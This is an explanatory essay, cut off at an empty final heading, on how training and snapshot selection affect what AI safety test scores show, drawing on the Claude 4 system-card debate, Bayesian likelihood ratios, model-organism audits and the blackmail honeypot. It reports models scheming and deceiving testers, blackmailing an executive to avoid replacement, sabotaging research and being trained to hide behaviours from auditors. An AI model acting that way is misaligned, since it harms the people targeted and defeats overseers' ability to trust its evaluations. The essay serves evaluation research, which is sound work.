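# How to Read an AI Safety Score in Light of How the Model Was Trained and Selected

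## What a safety score can show, and why training history matters

A safety score is a reported result on a test of how an AI model behaves, such as the share of runs in which the model took a harmful action. Developers of large language models publish these scores in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that they release with a new model. Readers use the scores to judge how the model will behave in ordinary use, which no test measures directly. How far a score supports that judgement depends partly on the test and partly on what the developer did to the model before reporting the result.

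Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, to examine an early version for sabotage. According to a passage of the system card quoted in *notes on claude 4 system card*, the purpose was to reduce the risk of blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. In Apollo's tests, the early version schemed and deceived "at such high rates" that Apollo advised against deploying it, inside or outside the company. Apollo did not test the released version, though Anthropic believed that a retest would have gone better.

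Suppose Apollo had run the retest, and the released model had misbehaved in one run out of a hundred. Training might have removed the tendency to deceive, or it might only have taught the model to get through scenarios like Apollo's. The score is consistent with either explanation, so a reader who wants to choose between them has to find out what happened to the model between the two tests.

### How a model is made, and where test results get in

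A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it responds to text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. For Claude Opus 4, according to its system card as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the collection included public web material up to March 2025, data from third parties and paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to it, and text that Anthropic generated. Willison calls this description vague.

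The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding the desired kinds of response. The model learns much of its behavior at this stage, including when to refuse. During fine-tuning, the developer saves and tests copies of the model, called snapshots, and eventually releases one to the public.

Test results can feed back into this process in several ways. Test questions, or close variants of them, can end up in the training data. A developer who sees a snapshot fail can change the rewards or write new training examples to correct the failure. A developer with a dozen snapshots can also keep only the one that scores best, which changes no weights but still determines which model the public gets. A model's optimization history is everything the developer did that could have changed the score.

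A system overfits when it matches its data so closely that its performance does not carry over to new cases. Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine-learning professor who has run public competitions for AI systems, gives the example of a system trained and tested on brain scans from the same patients. It finds every tumour because it has already seen the answers, but it fails on a new patient. Hiding the test questions does not always prevent this. Gal (2024) points out in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* that competitors can overfit to questions they have never seen, even if they learn only whether each new attempt did better than the last. Competition organisers therefore keep back a further set of questions for the final ranking. This is a held-out test, meaning one whose items and results nobody used to train or choose the model.

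### Evidence as a comparison

In this section, a model is aligned if it has the safe disposition that a test is meant to detect, in use as well as under test, and misaligned if it lacks that disposition. A good score is evidence that a model is aligned only to the extent that a misaligned model would have been less likely to get it. Knowing that an aligned model would score well is not enough, because a misaligned model might be just as likely to do so.

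Gal opens with an example from outside AI. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen cars switched into a low-pollution mode under laboratory conditions. On the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the level permitted in the US. Since these cars and genuinely clean cars both produced clean laboratory readings, a reading couldn't be used to tell them apart, however low it was.

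Two quantities make the comparison precise. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed score is from an aligned model than from a misaligned one, given the optimization history. When the ratio is one, as with the Volkswagen readings, the score is no evidence either way. The base rate is the probability that a model produced by a given process is aligned, before anyone looks at its score. If the process rarely yields aligned models, even a good score on a fairly discriminating test leaves considerable doubt about whether the model is aligned.

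Training against a test can change both quantities. It may make models safer, which raises the base rate. It may also help misaligned models pass, which moves the likelihood ratio towards one. The same training can therefore improve a model and make the test a poor measure of that improvement.

### The exchange over the Claude 4 system card

In May 2025 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this kind of complaint about the Claude 4 card as a whole. Anthropic had described running the same tests on many snapshots and using the results to guide training. nostalgebraist inferred an unstated stopping rule, which was to continue until enough of the tests came out well and then release the current snapshot. A company that follows this rule will always release a model that passes most of its tests, even if the model is bad, provided that training or luck can get a bad model through.

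nostalgebraist described a bad model that passes safety tests because it understands that it is being tested and behaves well in order to be released. Another kind passes without any such plan, because it has learned to avoid the bad behaviour in the particular cases the developer tests while keeping the tendency everywhere else. This can happen even if nobody trains on those cases. A developer who rejects every snapshot that fails may end up with one that passed by luck, and closely related models often fail very similar tests.

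On this reading, the card did little to rule such models out. Anthropic had counted how often the model remarked, unprompted, that a scenario seemed unreal, but only in one test, and earlier research had found behaviour resembling strategic deception in weaker models that made no such remarks. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was a schemer, but this doubt came from using the model and trusting that Anthropic had seen more than it published, and hardly at all from the evidence in the 120-page report. nostalgebraist proposed a set of held-out tests, run only on the final snapshot, but noted that if the snapshot fails, the developer will presumably try to fix it, and the tests will then have guided training after all.

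One of the two card authors who replied said that the description of the process was largely wrong. Most of the assessment had been adaptive, meaning that people and automated tools searched for inputs that would make the model misbehave, so there was often no fixed list of questions to train against. Some of the bad behaviours they found went into the report with little or no attempt to remove them. One was blackmail in a staged scenario, and the team had specifically declined to train on near copies of that scenario. The description did fit some mundane work, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. The alignment assessment was also not meant as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. In this co-author's view, the main grounds for release was evidence that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

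The other co-author said the actual stopping rule was closer to continuing until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was bad enough to delay the launch. The team had kept some track of which tests had informed training and gave more weight to the others, but the separation was not strict, and the team did not deliberately ignore any test until the end. This co-author also made what seems the best argument on Anthropic's side. A model that deceives skilfully at the end of training very probably deceived clumsily earlier, and Anthropic had tested early snapshots and similar past models. On this view, a long record of testing is reassuring because a deceptive model would have had many chances to slip up.

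These replies seriously weaken the charge that a pass was guaranteed, since a company that reports blackmail as an open problem and releases the model anyway is plainly not waiting for a clean result. But the underlying point still holds, as the first co-author conceded. With adaptive testing, a developer can iterate until its best testers no longer find anything, just as it can iterate until a model passes a fixed list of tests. Many of the same dynamics then apply, only somewhat later. The co-author also fully agreed that the methods would not catch everything in future models capable of covertly faking good behaviour.

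The remaining defence is one of degree: Anthropic had not iterated very hard against the assessment this time. Outsiders had to rely mainly on the authors' word for that, and the authors' memory was fallible. The first co-author wrote that the team had not tried to curb one of the problems, the model's habit of taking drastic initiative, but later withdrew the statement because there had been some mitigation, probably without much effect. The error suggests that an optimization history is hard to reconstruct from memory a few weeks later, even for people who were there. There is no reason to see bad faith in it.

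The argument from early slips also has a gap. An early snapshot did slip badly in Apollo's tests, but later training could have either removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it. Scores would improve in either case, so we can't tell from them which happened.

### Do the finished weights settle the matter?

One objection is that training history can't matter because a model is just its weights, which no longer change once training stops. The weights determine how the model will respond to every possible input, or at least the probability of each response. A copy of the file will behave the same way, whatever its history. If the model misbehaved in one run out of a hundred, learning how it was trained and selected doesn't change that count.

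Philosophers of science have debated the same question about theories. A theory accommodates a piece of data if its author designed it to fit, and predicts the data if it fits without having been designed to. Many people feel that prediction supports a theory more strongly. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that the facts used to build a hypothesis could not have refuted it, so they cannot support it. Colin Howson's reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), is an older form of the finished-weights objection. He holds that the content of a hypothesis is fixed, and a given fact either contradicts it or does not, however its author came up with it.

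In an example from Howson, someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and calculates the share that are black. They then hypothesize that the urn as a whole has about that share. They built the hypothesis entirely from the data, and the data support it very well.

The urn example works because the draws are random, so the tickets you saw can stand in for the ones you didn't see. Training against a test removes this basis for generalizing, because the developer has worked on the tested behaviours but not in the same way on the rest. The count is still accurate for the tested behaviours, but they may no longer be representative of the others.

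The objection is right that the weights settle how the model will behave everywhere, but training history still matters to a reader who has seen only a few hundred or a few thousand responses and wants to know about all the others. It is evidence about how the responses in the sample relate to the rest. Suppose two models both misbehaved in 1% of test runs, but the developer had repeatedly trained one of them on the test and not the other. If the two happen to be identical files, they will behave identically, but a reader who doesn't know this has good reason to expect worse behavior outside the test from the one trained on it.

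The philosopher Deborah Mayo's work helps identify when drilling is harmful. People complain that a hypothesis built to fit the data was bound to fit "no matter what", which Mayo notes can mean either no matter what the data are or no matter whether the hypothesis is true. A class's average exam mark, computed from the list of marks, will fit whatever list you started from, yet it could hardly fit if it were false. The same distinction applies to nostalgebraist's guarantee, "Whatever the tests, we train until the model passes". This is harmless if training can produce a pass only by making the model aligned, but ruinous if it can produce one about as easily in a misaligned model. Which of these holds is an empirical question about training, and knowing that a model was "trained on the test" does not settle it.

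Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Overfitting is easy because, as Votsis notes in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, one can always add a term to a polynomial to make the curve pass through a stray point. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same final data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and then correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. If they propose the same theory, Penny's success gives her no advantage. It also gives her none if the theories differ but we can inspect both and compare them directly, using scores that reward close fit and penalize each adjustable parameter. Her success matters when we do not know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at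 them, because it is then some evidence that she did not overfit.

A reader of a system card is in that last position. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's dispositions from its weights, so the training history helps the reader interpret the score. It may help even insiders. Roger White argued in 2003 that a successful prediction is evidence that the theorist's method of choosing theories is reliably aimed at the truth, while a fit the theorist designed is not. He thought that prediction keeps this advantage even for people who have all the available evidence, because nobody can fully see how reliable their own methods are. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's own staff, even with access to every snapshot, would learn something from a pass on a test they had never trained for.

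A pass on a test the model was trained against still has some value. John Worrall, a philosopher who has written on the question since the 1970s, gives probably the most useful account of how much. His example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate the wavelength from the pattern of light and dark bands in an experiment. The bands then support the completed theory, but only if there is already independent reason to think that light is a wave. Worrall says that evidence used in this way supplies no further support for the general theory. The same reasoning applies to a model that its developer trained until it stopped lying in a set of test scenarios. The good score supports the claim that the model is now honest in those scenarios, but it supports the claim that the model is honest in general only if we have independent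 reason to believe that this kind of training generalizes.

That something else might be evidence that a single disposition lies behind the model's good answers, which would restore some of the value of a score, even one with a bad history. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher and Marc Lange's reply to it suggest why. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and forecasts the hundredth. Another person forecasts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. We trust the second person's last forecast far more, since guessing 99 tosses by luck is very unlikely. Lange changed the case so that the tosses simply alternate between tails and heads, and now both people seem equally believable about the hundredth. He concluded that we had distrusted the first person's forecast because we suspected the recited list was a patchwork, in which getting one entry right is no evidence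 about the next. The brittle model in nostalgebraist's comment is a patchwork in this sense.

Worrall also argues, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), that whether the theory or the evidence came first does not matter in itself. Einstein gets credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, because he did not use it to build general relativity. By the same reasoning, a safety test scenario that has existed for years is as good as one written yesterday, provided that neither it nor anything learned from it shaped the model.

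Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, observes that people can fake or massage data to match a hypothesis they already hold, which is impossible if the data came first. Developers who write their own tests after training can similarly make them easy. An old public test protects against that, but it is also the most likely to have leaked into training. The safest choice is a test that outsiders fixed in advance and the developer never saw.

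## Calculating how far a score should move you

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a model is aligned are the probability that it is aligned divided by the probability that it is misaligned, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is even odds. For a model that has passed a safety test, the rule is:

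odds(aligned | pass, history) = [P(pass | aligned, history) / P(pass | misaligned, history)] × odds(aligned | history)

P is probability, the vertical bar means "given", and "history" is the optimization history. The left-hand side is what the reader wants to know. On the right, the fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, and the last term is the base rate written as odds.

The top of the fraction is the share of aligned models with this history that pass. It is usually high but rarely 100%, because an aligned model can fail through clumsiness or because a scenario was ambiguous. The bottom is the share of misaligned models with this history that pass. This share usually determines how far the score should move you, and it is the hardest to find out. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, asked about it: if Claude 4 were deceptive and misaligned, "wouldn't you have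 observed the same things you're reporting here?"

Training against a test can change both the prior odds that a model is aligned and the likelihood ratio of a passing score. Arguments about whether developers should train on their safety tests often go wrong by considering only one of these effects. A training method that cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1 makes a pass uninformative. But if the method also raises the prior odds more than ninefold, models that pass are still more likely to be aligned than models that pass without that training.

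### The standard example

Suppose a developer's methods produce an aligned model 10% of the time, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass a test that none of them were trained on. (The numbers come from a thought experiment that AI safety researchers have debated online.) Before the test, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9. A pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 90/10, or 9. This gives even odds, so the probability of alignment rises from 10% to 50%.

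A model that passes has only an even chance of being aligned, even though the test is right nine times out of ten. Of a thousand such models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too.

Now suppose the developer trains on the test and the training does nothing for alignment, so the base rate stays at 10%. Aligned models now pass 99% of the time and misaligned ones 95%, which lowers the ratio to 1.04. Of the thousand models, 99 aligned and 855 misaligned ones pass. The developer's results look far better, since 95% of its models pass, up from 18%, but a pass now raises the probability of alignment only from 10% to 10.4%.

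The training weakens the evidence from a failure less than the evidence from a pass. Before the training, 90% of misaligned models failed and 10% of aligned ones did, so a failure favored misalignment by 9 to 1. Afterwards the figures are 5% and 1%, so a failure still favors misalignment by 5 to 1 and lowers the probability of alignment from 10% to about 2%. Failures are much rarer, though, at 46 in the thousand compared with 820 before. A reader can reasonably give little weight to good results on a test that models were heavily trained to pass and still worry about the few bad ones.

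In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced something close to this on purpose. They trained copies of an openly available language model to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then tried to get the copies to confess. Not confessing counts as a pass here. Copies trained on example conversations confessed on about 9% of prompts, and copies trained on documents describing the behaviour confessed on about 51%. The researchers then trained the copies not to confess, and the more effective of their two methods reduced those rates to about 1% and 2% while the hidden behaviours remained.

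Assuming an innocent model never confesses, one answer without a confession from a document-trained copy had a likelihood ratio of about 2 before this training and 1.02 after it. The researchers were trying to produce concealment, so this is a worst case and doesn't show what ordinary safety training does. It does show that the bad half of the standard example can happen: training can leave every model as misaligned as before and make the question nearly useless. A confession would still be strong evidence of misalignment, so asking many times helps somewhat. If each prompt were an independent chance, a model that confesses 2% of the time would get through fifty prompts without confessing only about 36% of the time. But the 2% is an average over models, and some of them may never confess.

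A test becomes worse than useless when misaligned models pass it more often than aligned ones. For example, a developer might reward its models for reporting few mistakes. A mostly aligned model would admit its small mistakes and sometimes fail the test, while a misaligned model would deny making any. If 60% of aligned and 95% of misaligned models pass, a pass lowers the probability of alignment from 10% to 6.6%, and a failure raises it to 47%. A developer who releases only models that pass is therefore less likely to release an aligned one than a developer who releases the first model it makes.

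### When the reader does not know the history

Outside readers often can't tell whether a developer trained on a test. If there is an even chance that it did, and this chance doesn't depend on whether the model is aligned, then each pass rate is the average of the rates with and without that training. This gives 94.5% for aligned models and 52.5% for misaligned ones. The ratio is 1.8, so a pass raises the probability of alignment from 10% to 16.7%.

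Averaging the two answers, 50% and 10.4%, to get about 30% is wrong because a pass is also evidence about whether the developer trained the model on the test. About 95% of models trained on the test pass it, compared with 18% of the others, so a pass raises the probability of such training from 50% to 84%. A model that passes was therefore probably trained on the test, in which case the pass means little.

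Even a modest suspicion that the developer trained on the test substantially reduces how far a pass should move the reader. If the reader initially sees a one-in-ten chance of this, a pass gives 35% instead of 50%, and the suspicion itself grows from 10% to 37%. Conversely, a reader who initially thought the chance was even, and then got convincing proof that nobody had trained on the test, could move from 16.7% to 50% without any change in the score.

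### A worthless score on a safer model

Suppose instead that the training does more than help models pass, and raises the base rate from 10% to 60%, with pass rates still at 99% and 95%. The prior odds are then 1.5 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.04 for the pass gives a probability of about 61%. A reader who knew that the training had worked could have said 60% before anyone ran the test, so the pass added only about one percentage point.

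A model with this history is more likely to be aligned than one that passed the untouched test, where the probability was only 50%. If training on the test raises the base rate above the break-even point of about 49%, the passing models are safer than they would have been if the developer had left the test alone, even though the test now measures very little.

This also changes the case where the reader doesn't know the model's history, because training and alignment are no longer independent. If there is an even chance that the developer did such training, the reader starts at 35% and a pass raises that to 59%, mainly because it suggests that the useful training took place.

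All of this depends on the 60%, which needs support from evidence that this kind of training changes behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. As in Worrall's sodium-light example, the support can't come from the same test. If the training works, 97% of the developer's models will pass, and if it does nothing, 95% will, so even a long record of passes barely distinguishes the two possibilities. A developer could instead apply the recipe to earlier models and check them on tests that played no part in their training. It could also plant a bad behaviour in a model, apply the recipe, and look for the behaviour in unrelated settings. The training against confession in *AuditBench* would have failed that check.

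Without such evidence, a reader might reasonably think the recipe is equally likely to give a base rate of 60% or leave it at 10%. That reader starts at 35%, and a pass raises the estimate to 36%.

### Where the inputs could come from

The numbers in the standard example are invented, so a reader of a real report needs a way to estimate them. *calibrating alignment evals*, an online essay, points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different when the test detects 60% of misaligned models than when it detects 99%. If we keep the 10% base rate of aligned models and assume that 90% of them pass, a model that passes the weaker test has a 20% probability of being aligned, and one that passes the stronger test has a 91% probability. The essay proposes planting known faults in models and counting how many the test finds.

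Researchers call these deliberately flawed models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used them to test Anthropic's own audit. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and added two benign versions. A human auditor working with an automated auditing agent had two hours to tell the saboteurs from the benign models, and classified all five correctly.

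Taken at face value, that result gives an infinite likelihood ratio, because no saboteur passed. But there were only three saboteurs. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each group, which gives pass rates of 75% for benign models and 20% for saboteurs, and a ratio of 3.75. With a base rate of 10%, a pass then raises the probability that a model is benign to 29%. Working alone, the automated agent singled out only one saboteur. If both benign models count as passes, the same correction gives a ratio of 1.25, and a pass raises the probability to only 12%.

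Even these figures may be off in either direction. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, which made the audit easier than it would be with a schemer. But the two benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models the public uses, and the researchers say the saboteurs would have been trivial to spot next to better-behaved models.

The larger collection in *AuditBench* has 56 models with fourteen hidden behaviours. An automated investigator questioned each model, using various tools, and then made ten guesses at what was wrong with it. On average, one of the guesses was right 51.3% of the time for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned the same behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. If we treat a miss as a pass and suppose that 90% of aligned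 models would pass, the likelihood ratio is between 1.2 and 1.8, depending only on how the researchers made the test models. These ratios are rough, because naming a hidden behaviour is harder than noticing that something is off, and because the collection has no aligned models, so the 90% comes from the standard example. Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly conclude that we should stay uncertain, since we don't know which kind of training best resembles future models.

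The problem remains even when researchers match the test models more carefully. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models by seven methods and adjusted the training until the models in each family showed their planted quirk about equally often. How easily researchers could find the quirk still varied greatly with the training method. They used tools that read a model's internal workings, so the result applies to behavioural tests only by analogy.

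Some model organisms are also damaged. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes one whose makers had trained it to answer only yes or no. It gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision, which made auditing it less successful. A tester who counted that as successful concealment would be measuring the damage instead. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make the audit too easy. I see no single adjustment that would correct for both problems.

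The highest ratios come from stand-ins for a misaligned model that make no attempt to look good. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions about how an AI should act. It chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirmed that the questions detect obvious misalignment, which was the purpose of the test. But putting those figures into the formula gives a ratio of about 99 for a single good answer, enough to raise a 10% probability that a model is aligned to 92%. The same result shows that the model can tell the aligned answer from the misaligned one, so a misaligned model with a reason to look good could choose the aligned answer every time.

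Test models can help estimate the likelihood ratio but not the base rate, because the researchers decided how many to make. Developers look to earlier releases for the base rate. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes one claim, headed "Prior expectations", about experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and a separate claim about the alignment assessment. This closely matches the division between base rate and likelihood ratio, and it is a good way to set out such an argument.

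Earlier models are an imperfect guide, though, because training methods keep changing. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), an analysis of Claude Opus 4 that drew partly on experience with similar models, set conditions under which its conclusions would extend to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The reasoning may also be circular if people consider the earlier models aligned mainly because they passed earlier versions of the same tests.

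Records of real use partly avoid this circularity. When Anthropic assessed several models that had already been in public use for a while, it took that use as some assurance against further major surprises. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use caught attempts to get around safeguards, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. This figure is useful because nobody staged the situations. But it is a share of responses, whereas a base rate is a share of models, and it includes only the attempts that monitoring detected.

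The remaining option is expert judgement. In the saboteur experiment, the auditor put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each benign model below 50%. These figures are hard to reuse because they already combine the auditor's starting opinion with the evidence. A 97% estimate implies a likelihood ratio of about 32 if the auditor started from even odds, and about 290 if the auditor started from 10%. A reader who took the 97% as a base rate and then multiplied by the audit's ratio would count the audit twice.

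It would be better to ask experts before anyone runs the test, which is roughly what *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) does. Forecasters get a dataset of a thousand training examples, the training recipe, and the model's existing rate of bad answers on 200 multiple-choice questions about one kind of failure. They estimate the probability that the training will significantly increase that rate. This is about as close as anyone has come to asking for a base rate from history alone. However, the forecasters are predicting another test result, so even a perfect forecaster would only tell us the score in advance.

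### Reporting a range

A single figure would be misleading because the inputs are so rough. It is more honest to pick a low and a high value for both the base rate and the likelihood ratio, give reasons for each, and report the lowest and highest results. The table gives the probability that a model that passed is aligned.

| Base rate | Ratio 1.04 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 18% | 50% |
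| 30% | 31% | 46% | 79% |
| 60% | 61% | 75% | 93% |

Someone who thinks the base rate is between 10% and 30%, and suspects fairly heavy training on the test, might use ratios from 1.04 to 2. They would then report 10% to 30% before the score and 10% to 46% after it. Giving both ranges matters because people who see only "up to 46%" may credit the test with all of it, when most of it was there beforehand. If the plausible ratios run from below 1 to above 1, the reader doesn't know whether a pass should raise or lower the estimate, and should probably keep the base rate.

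### Scores that are not pass or fail

Most published scores are rates, such as one bad run in a hundred. A developer can turn a rate into a pass by choosing a cut-off, but each possible score has its own likelihood ratio. *Quick Thoughts on Ensembling Detectors*, a set of notes by awestover, explains this for detectors of bad behaviour. Suppose aligned models misbehave in 0.5% of test runs and misaligned ones in 5%, and the runs are independent. No bad runs in a hundred gives a ratio of about 100 in favour of alignment. One bad run gives about 10, two give roughly 1, and three give 11 to 1 against it. If a developer announced only that the model had "at most one" bad run, that would combine the first two results and give a ratio of about 25.

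These large ratios depend on every misaligned model misbehaving at the same 5% rate. If one misaligned model in ten behaves exactly like an aligned model during tests, the ratio can't go above 10, no matter how many runs the developer adds. If training on the test has lowered every misaligned model's rate to 0.5%, the ratio is 1 for every score.

Comparing rates between models is also risky. Anthropic warns about its own frequency estimates that testers searching for failures tend to end up with scenarios tailored to the models they were working on, so a different model may score better only because nobody looked for its weak spot. Averages can hide evidence too. Two of the three saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained scored about the same on average as the benign models, although some of their transcripts contained open sabotage and statements of intent. The auditor identified them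 by reading the worst-scoring transcripts one at a time.

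## Checking whether the test or similar data was trained on

A model's exposure to a test, meaning how closely its training data resembled the test, is a matter of degree. The data may contain the test's own items, or new items built to the same design. They may show the tested behaviour in another format, or include articles that describe the test. Or they may teach only general principles, without covering the tested situation. A good score is usually stronger evidence of alignment when the training data are less like the test, because a misaligned model can learn less from them about how to pass. But exposure is also harder to detect in that case, because most checks look for copied text.

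### The blackmail test

The best-documented example comes from Anthropic's 2025 research on "agentic misalignment", its term for AI agents that deliberately choose harmful actions on their own. An agent is a model that uses tools such as email, as well as answering questions. In the best-known scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI that oversees email at a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is about to replace it with a system that has the opposite goals, and that Kyle is having an affair. The designers ruled out honest ways to prevent the replacement by specifying that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive can't be reached. Researchers call a staged temptation like this a honeypot evaluation.

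Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%. Anthropic later added two more honeypots, in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes.

Anthropic also released the code so that others could repeat and extend the experiments. Any developer can therefore copy the scenario, imitate it, or accidentally pick up accounts of it from the web.

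### The exact items

A model trained on the test's items, paired with good responses, can learn only how to respond to those items. Misaligned models then pass almost as often as aligned ones, as in the standard example, where heavy training cut the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1.04. If only some items leaked, the developer can drop them and recalculate the score from the rest.

Developers find leaked items mainly by searching for overlapping text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three filters that the company used to keep tests of abilities such as maths and coding out of the training data. The first removed any document that contained at least five of a test's question-and-answer pairs word for word. The second split documents and tests into runs of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and dropped any document with more than 40% overlap. The third searched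 for canary strings, distinctive character sequences that some test writers embed in their files so that developers can recognise and exclude those files.

Even together, the filters let some test material through. Anthropic found rephrased questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in the training data, along with official solutions and answers written by models. In one transcript, Claude reached the last step of a solution, where it had to add 27,903 and 32,768, and wrote 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the competition problem, so the model had probably memorised it. Such clues are rare in safety tests, because a refusal to blackmail Kyle looks the same whether the model memorised it or would refuse at any company.

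Searching for a canary string misses test items that were copied without it, and searching for exact text misses items that were reworded. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take improper shortcuts, cites earlier research in which exact-text searches missed paraphrased items. It also cites work on datasets derived from a test, which can leak the test without repeating any of it word for word.

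*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check. The researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of tests, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. They compared only the task descriptions, not the answers or scoring criteria, so the check wasn't designed to catch training data that revealed how a test is scored. That would be a serious gap for a safety test, because a misaligned model trained on data showing what the testers count as misbehaviour would have most of what it needs to pass.

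Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can change the names, company and wording of an item and see whether the score gets worse, as it should if the model had memorised the item. Small changes can also affect the score for other reasons. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail Kyle under the original prompt but did so 12% of the time after a small addition, and nobody has suggested that Meta trained it on the test.

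As a control, the tester can run both versions on older models that can't have seen the test. If the new model's failure rate rises from 1% to 10% after the rewording while the older models' rates barely move, exposure is a plausible explanation. If every model's rate rises by a similar amount, the new wording is probably just more likely to elicit the bad behavior.

A developer's own statement is often the only direct evidence of whether a model was trained on a test, and it can be wrong. Anthropic first wrote in the Opus 4.5 card that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. It soon corrected the card to say that the training data had mixed puzzles from the public training and public test sets. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. This mistake involved a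 well-known test with clearly labelled files, and it will be much harder for a developer to track which training scenarios merely resemble a safety test.

### New items of the same design

The most informative experiments on this kind of exposure come from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to remove the behaviour that the blackmail test had uncovered. The company first tried training against the test. It had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system to avoid being shut down.

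The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on these scenarios and measured how often the copies misbehaved, averaged over the blackmail, research-sabotage and framing honeypots. Without this training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens), after filtering out any in which the AI gave in to the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every remaining transcript showed a model behaving well in a situation very like the test. Filtering with the scoring model that Anthropic used in ordinary training worked even less well.

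The quality of the responses made the difference. The researchers generated them with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and firmly opposed to deception, then deleted the instructions before training. The resulting responses more often explained why the action would be wrong, while the earlier ones tended simply not to take it. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%. Dataset size does not explain this, because the pattern held when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts. Increasing the best kind of data from about 29 million tokens to about 85 million lowered the rate to about 1%.

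Readers can't tell how much training on look-alike scenarios affected a score just from knowing that the developer did it. One dataset cut the failure rate by a third, while another with the same exposure to such scenarios cut it by more than four-fifths.

The researchers also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one AI plays out many different scenarios with the model being tested and another grades that model's behaviour. Training on the look-alike honeypots did not reduce misalignment on this assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

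The table shows how training on look-alikes affects the evidence in the worst case, where that training changes the model's behavior only in the tested situations. It uses the standard 10% base rate and the assumptions that aligned models never fail, that misaligned ones fail at the rates measured for Sonnet 4, and that runs are independent.

| Training on look-alike honeypots | Failure rate | Misaligned models with ten clean runs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of alignment after ten clean runs |
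|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 8% | 12 | 57% |
| Filtered transcripts | 15% | 20% | 5.1 | 36% |
| Better-reasoned responses | 3% | 74% | 1.4 | 13% |
| More of the same | 1% | 90% | 1.1 | 11% |

More test runs would recover some of the lost evidence, as with the confessions in *AuditBench*, but not for models that have stopped failing altogether.

A text search would find little here, because the generated scenarios share the test's plot but not its wording. Comparing them by meaning would work better, but someone has to decide how similar is too similar, and there is no natural cut-off between "an AI blackmails an executive" and "an AI faces an ethical choice at work". The developer can more simply check its own record of why it made the data. An outsider has to write honeypots with a different structure and see whether the good behaviour carries over.

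One easy way to vary a test is to change the AI's name. Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model's good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character, and that under another name it behaved more like the other AIs described in its training data. A test that uses only the name from training would not detect this difference.

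### The same behaviour in another format

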